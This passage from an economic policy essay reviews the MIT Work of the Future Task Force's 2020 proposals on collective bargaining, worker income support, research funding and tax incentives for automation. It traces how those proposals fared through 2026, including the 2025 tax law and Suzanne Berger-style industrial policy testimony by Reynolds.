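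The hospitality union UNITE HERE shows what bargaining over technology can achieve under existing law. Starting in 2018, it won agreements with all of its major employers. Under these agreements, workers get up to six months' notice of new technology and the right to negotiate over it, and those who lose their jobs to it get retraining, severance pay and first consideration for new positions. Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, consulted its unions early when it designed new clinics in Southern California, and had nurses and doctors test the equipment in simulations. Autor and colleagues did not report whether either arrangement saved jobs. Both also depended on existing unions, and most private-sector workers do not have one.

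Autor and colleagues proposed changing the law to strengthen protection and enforcement for workers trying to bargain collectively, allow new forms of representation such as works councils and board seats, and protect domestic workers, farm workers and independent contractors from retaliation for organizing. They acknowledged that unions after the Second World War had at times been "arguably too strong", raising costs and weakening the incentive to improve technology. Union supporters fear that relaxing the ban on employer-supported committees would bring back committees that employers control. President Clinton vetoed a bill to relax the ban in 1996 for that reason. The Task Force wanted new institutions that would not undermine existing unions, but did not explain how to write such a law.

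They also wrongly claimed that Congress had amended the Act only once, to weaken it. They were thinking of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted strikes and other union activities. Congress amended the Act again in 1959, to tighten limits on picketing and boycotts, and in 1974, to extend coverage to workers at nonprofit hospitals. Elsewhere in the report they wrote more carefully that Congress had not "substantially" amended it since Taft-Hartley.

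In March 2021 the House passed the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which would have introduced fines for retaliating against organizers and made it harder for employers to treat workers as contractors. The bill covered the first of the Task Force's proposed changes and part of the third, but not works councils, board seats, or the exclusion of farm and domestic workers. The Senate never voted on it. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *The new Congress can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage* still recommended labor law reform, which would face a filibuster, as would a minimum wage increase.

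### Guaranteed income and health insurance

Autor and colleagues left out two larger reforms. They did not discuss a guaranteed income, a regular cash payment that does not depend on having a job, because they considered the evidence "highly preliminary", and referred readers to a brief by Tavneet Suri, another Task Force member. They made no proposal on health insurance, which they said was outside their mandate.

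The decision on health insurance is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, which calls the employer-based system "dysfunctional" and lists portable benefits among the reforms the country needs. Americans insured through an employer can lose their coverage along with their job, which makes displacement more costly and changing jobs riskier.

Leaving out guaranteed income made more sense in 2020, when the Task Force expected plenty of jobs. But a minimum wage helps only people who have a job, unemployment insurance helps only people who recently had one, and collective bargaining requires an employer to bargain with. None of the three would provide an income to a graduate who cannot find a first job because companies are using AI for work beginners used to do.

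## Steering technology toward helping workers, from 2020 to 2026

Training and labor law help workers cope with whatever machines their employers buy, but the Task Force also wanted to influence which machines employers bought. Autor and colleagues proposed more federal research on technology that augments workers, help for small manufacturers, investment in more parts of the country, and an end to tax rules that favor equipment over labor. Since then Congress has spent heavily on American manufacturing, but it has made permanent the main tax break the Task Force wanted to end.

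### Research, small manufacturers and regions

The case for federal research rested largely on history. The armed forces paid for the first digital computers, and for several years NASA bought 60 percent of the integrated circuits made in the United States. Autor and colleagues worried that the federal share of American research and development funding had fallen from about 40 percent in 1985 to about 25 percent in 2015. Companies had made up the difference, but they prefer projects close to market, so the Task Force doubted that their money could replace public funding for basic research.

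Some of the new funding would go to human-centered AI, which is designed around its users, and to collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Autor and colleagues did not name an amount and said choosing the mix of programs was beyond their scope. They suggested an existing National Science Foundation program on work and technology as a template.

The history is good evidence that public money can create industries. It is much weaker evidence that officials can choose technologies for their effect on workers, because the armed forces did not consider workers such as typists when they funded computers. Autor and colleagues acknowledged that the research had not necessarily aimed to create jobs.

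Their proposals for small firms and regions were brief. Federal agencies would look for ways to help small and mid-sized manufacturers upgrade their technology, and "relatively modest" funds would build on universities and entrepreneurs outside the leading centers. Autor and colleagues wanted more technology overall, but they proposed ending a tax break for machines because they objected to firms automating tasks only because the tax code made it profitable. A small manufacturer that lost the tax break would pay more for its first robot, and they did not say whether the new help would offset that cost.

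### Why taxes might favor machines

The tax argument came from a Task Force brief by Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and Andrea Manera, then a doctoral student at MIT. Acemoglu told MIT News that, because of payroll and income taxes, an employer had to spend $125 for a worker to take home $100, an effective tax rate of 25 percent. That rate had barely changed since the 1980s, while the rate on equipment and software had fallen from about 15 percent in the 1980s and 1990s to about 5 percent. He attributed the fall mainly to accelerated depreciation, which lets a firm deduct the cost of equipment sooner than the equipment wears out. He also mentioned lower taxes on investors and the growing number of businesses organized as S corporations, whose profits are taxed only as their owners' income.

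Suppose a worker takes home $50,000 a year, and a machine can do the job equally well. With a 25 percent tax, the worker costs the firm $62,500. With a 5 percent tax, a machine that costs $59,500 a year before tax comes to about the same. The firm will therefore choose the machine even if it costs up to about 19 percent more than the worker before tax (1.25 ÷ 1.05 = 1.19). In that range, automation raises the firm's profit only because of the tax difference, and the economy uses more resources to get the same work done.

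Acemoglu gave the example of a task that ten workers could do for a total of $950,000 ($95,000 each) and that software could do for $1 million. After tax, the workers cost $1,187,500 and the software $1,050,000, so the firm buys the software. He recommended returning to the tax structure of the 1990s. But with a 15 percent tax, the software would cost $1,150,000, and the firm would still buy it. Removing the bias completely would also require lower taxes on labor. Acemoglu favored cutting payroll taxes but thought this unlikely when the government was running large deficits.

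Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible taxes on capital and labor would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. These estimates come from an economic model and are for a much larger reform than the Task Force proposed.

Ending accelerated depreciation would have a smaller effect. If a company buys a $100,000 machine and deducts the full cost at once, a 21 percent corporate tax rate saves it $21,000 in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves it $4,200 a year, for a total worth about $18,100 today at 8 percent interest. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about 3 percent of the machine's price. It is worth more for equipment that firms would otherwise deduct over more years, but ending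 it would still leave most of the 19 percent gap.

The Task Force also wanted S corporations to pay the corporate income tax, because their owners can lower their taxes by relabeling income from their work as profit.

### Whether cheaper machines cost jobs

Critics answered that the tax code was not biased and that cheaper machines were good for workers. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, pointed out that companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct a machine just as quickly treats the two alike. This is true of the company's own deductions, but the comparison leaves out the payroll and income taxes that make up Acemoglu's 25 percent.

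In *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, wrote that employers pass payroll taxes on to workers through lower wages, so the taxes do not make labor more expensive. If so, the real gap is smaller than 19 percent. But an employer cannot pass the tax on to someone who already earns the minimum wage, and many of the workers the Task Force was concerned about earn little more than that.

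ITIF also disputed the idea of so-so technologies. It argued that a fair assessment of self-checkout would count the time customers used to spend waiting for a cashier. It added that investment in machinery benefits other companies too, so the government should subsidize it. ITIF and Watson, of the Tax Foundation, both cited a study of robots in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, though it also found some evidence of harm to low-skilled workers. The study does not settle the argument about taxes. Acemoglu was concerned about machines that firms would not have bought without the tax advantage, and most of the robots in the study might have been worth buying anyway.

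In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Curtis, Garrett and colleagues tested the tax breaks more directly. They used confidential census records to follow American factories over time and compare the effects of tax policies that made investment cheaper. Investment and employment both rose, but wages and productivity did not. The paper's Census Bureau edition attributes the increases mainly to lower production costs, which led factories to use more of everything, including labor. Production workers benefited further because the new equipment needed people to run it.

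These results don't fit either side's argument well. Factory employment should have fallen if the tax break had mainly paid for machines that replaced workers, and productivity and pay should have risen if cheap investment reliably raised them, as Watson and ITIF argued. According to the Tax Foundation, an earlier study by three of the same economists found that employment rose by 2.1 percent in the places that gained most from the tax break between 2002 and 2011, with mixed effects on wages.

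Comparisons like these cannot show how many of the jobs came at the expense of factories or places that benefited less from the tax break. They also mostly concern the factory equipment of the time. Software that handles insurance claims may not need a clerk the way a machine tool needs an operator. The evidence therefore weakens the Task Force's case against the tax break in manufacturing, but is less relevant to AI in offices.

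Congress instead expanded the tax break for equipment. The share of an equipment purchase that a business could deduct in the first year had fallen to 40 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *OBBB Restores 100% First-Year Bonus Depreciation* (2025). The tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 permanently restored it to 100 percent for property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to EY (2025) and IRS guidance (2026). The law also created a temporary deduction for the full cost of certain new factory buildings. Autor and colleagues had objected in 2020 that accelerated depreciation was supposed to be temporary. If the factory studies are a guide, the new law may add manufacturing jobs without raising pay.

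### Reynolds at the National Economic Council

Reynolds advised the White House on manufacturing while Congress passed three large investment laws. The infrastructure law became law in November 2021, followed by the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion to rebuild the American semiconductor industry. All three laws affected her area of responsibility, but many people work on such legislation, so her post alone does not show how much she contributed to any of them.

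The CHIPS and Science Act did some of what the Task Force had asked for. For example, it authorized $10 billion for technology hubs outside the established centers, though Congress later provided only a fraction of that amount. But the act's main purpose was to make the United States less dependent on foreign chips. Subsidizing chip factories may create good jobs, but it is a different policy from funding research on tools that augment workers.

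Reynolds defended the results when she testified to a House subcommittee on February 12, 2025. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI in Manufacturing* (2025), she said that spending on factory construction had tripled since 2021, that companies had invested $450 billion in semiconductor production, and that each federal dollar had brought in between four and seven private dollars. Some companies would have built factories without a subsidy, however, so that ratio doesn't show how much investment the subsidies caused. Reynolds also criticized the new Trump administration for holding up already committed federal money. At least part of the policy survived the change of government, because the 2025 tax law later made the tax credit for chip factories more generous.

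### From bad jobs to scarce workers

At the hearing, which was about AI in manufacturing, Reynolds began with how slowly small and mid-sized firms adopt technology. She wanted the federal government to match what states such as Indiana, Massachusetts and Michigan spend on helping firms adopt it. She also proposed incentives for large federal contractors to help their suppliers use AI, and she wanted the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal advisory service for smaller manufacturers, to do more to help those firms adopt digital tools. These proposals are more specific than the Task Force's single recommendation on small firms.

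She also said that the country could be short of nearly two million manufacturing workers by 2033 and needed to teach digital skills to current workers and attract new ones. She recommended apprenticeships, partnerships between universities and community colleges, and efforts to recruit women, who make up about 30 percent of the manufacturing workforce. Women in manufacturing earn 16 percent more than the national median for women, but inflexible hours may put some women off.

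Reynolds also told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that hourly pay for nonsupervisory workers in manufacturing is below the average for all industries. Some of the two million jobs in the predicted shortage might therefore be easier to fill if employers offered more. Reynolds hoped that technology would raise productivity and that this would raise wages. But the gap between productivity and pay was the central problem in the 2020 report, and the factory studies found no wage gains from cheaper investment.

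Reynolds still addressed wages and inequality. When Representative Jan Schakowsky asked whether AI would take ordinary workers' jobs, Reynolds answered that technology had already increased inequality and hollowed out many middle-class jobs. She thought AI could help workers with less education by guiding them through tasks they had not been trained to do. She did not mention unions, the minimum wage or unemployment insurance in her opening statement.

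Her next large project was editing *Priority Technologies*, a book the MIT Press published in April 2026. In it, MIT faculty members write about critical minerals, semiconductors, biomanufacturing, quantum computing, drones and advanced manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Reynolds discusses in her chapter how advanced manufacturing supports national security and economic competitiveness, and how AI, robots and 3D printing can help with weaknesses in supply chains. In MIT's *How to expand the US economy*, she said that the United States could "leapfrog competitors and gain an advantage" in each of the six areas.

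Workers are still part of this argument, partly as a resource the country needs more of. CSIS's *The Next Industrial Revolution*, a podcast episode about the chapter, lists skilled workers and manufacturing capacity among the things innovation needs to succeed. The book's subtitle also includes "shared prosperity", the phrase MIT's president used when he set up the Task Force.

In a June 2026 Bloomberg op-ed, *How the US Could 'Win AI' But Lose the Tech Race*, Reynolds and the economist Simon Johnson called for investment in the same six areas (Johnson and Reynolds, 2026). According to MIT News, they argued that invention matters, but that the country quickest to put new ideas to good use will lead in technology. Slow adoption had been partly reassuring in 2020 because it gave workers time to prepare, but by 2026 Reynolds was treating it mainly as a weakness.

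Reynolds may have changed her mind less than it seems. She already studied manufacturing when she joined the Task Force, and in 2019 she predicted a labor shortage. Autor and colleagues had also wanted small manufacturers to adopt more technology. A committee on manufacturing and a book on strategic technologies naturally call for different recommendations from a report on work. But the two programs can lead to different policies, because a government that wants more chips or drones can count a highly automated factory as a success even if it employs few people.

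### Can the government favor tools that augment workers?

In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson published a more specific program for what they call pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. To favor such tools, officials would need a way to recognize them, preferably before employers had used them for years.

ITIF had argued in 2020 that this could not be done through the tax code. It imagined a tax inspector insisting that a machine had replaced a worker while the company denied it. Acemoglu and his co-authors, who did not want to tax machine tools or the many computer applications that people work closely with, had already admitted that identifying the right cases was "a challenge for the tax code".

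One example from the 2025 hearing suggests how hard it is to steer technology toward helping workers. Barbara Humpton, the head of Siemens USA, described typing a request to sort some items by size and watching a computer write the code for the robot. Cheaper programming could bring robots to small factories that could not afford them before. The tool helps operators who cannot program, but it also makes robot programmers' skills less scarce and may replace whoever sorted the items by hand.

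Jason Oxman, who leads a trade association for technology companies, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce about an Ericsson factory in Texas where automation had raised output per employee by 120 percent. He said that such tools "don't replace humans". But at that rate, about 45 people can produce what used to take 100. Whether the factory needs fewer workers depends on how much more it can sell, and an official examining the technology in advance could not have known that.

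If accelerated depreciation ended for everyone, as the Task Force proposed, nobody would have to decide which machines replace workers. But the change would also discourage firms from buying the machines that create work for people, including the machine tools that Acemoglu and his co-authors wanted to spare.

Officials have to use judgment when they award research grants, but their mistakes do less damage. If the government funds a collaborative robot that turns out to replace people, it has wasted some money and perhaps sped up a bad technology, but it has not stopped anyone from developing a better one. However, grants may not change much. Companies now pay for most research, and they will build whatever their customers want to buy, which is often a way to spend less on labor.

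Government purchasing has more influence over what companies sell, as NASA's purchases of integrated circuits showed. Reynolds proposed using federal contracts to spread AI among suppliers. The government could also require those suppliers to train their workers or consult them about new tools, though her opening statement did not propose this. Such requirements would be easier to check than a claim that a tool augments workers, since an inspector can see whether a company ran a training course.

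Consulting workers also gives some of the judgment to people who know the job. Autor and colleagues cited research on health care software which found that staff accept new systems more readily, and the systems work better, when managers involve staff early. They also described Japanese car engineers of the 1980s and 1990s, who designed production around what workers could contribute, while American engineers treated machinery and people separately. These examples suggest that a technology's effect depends partly on decisions inside the firm, which a research agency or tax office does not control.

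But workers without a union usually have no right to take part in those decisions. AI also makes early judgments by officials or workers less reliable, because a developer can change what a tool does after an employer has installed it. Unlike a nail gun, which will always need a roofer, an AI assistant that guides a technician through a repair this year may be able to direct a robot through the same repair after an update.
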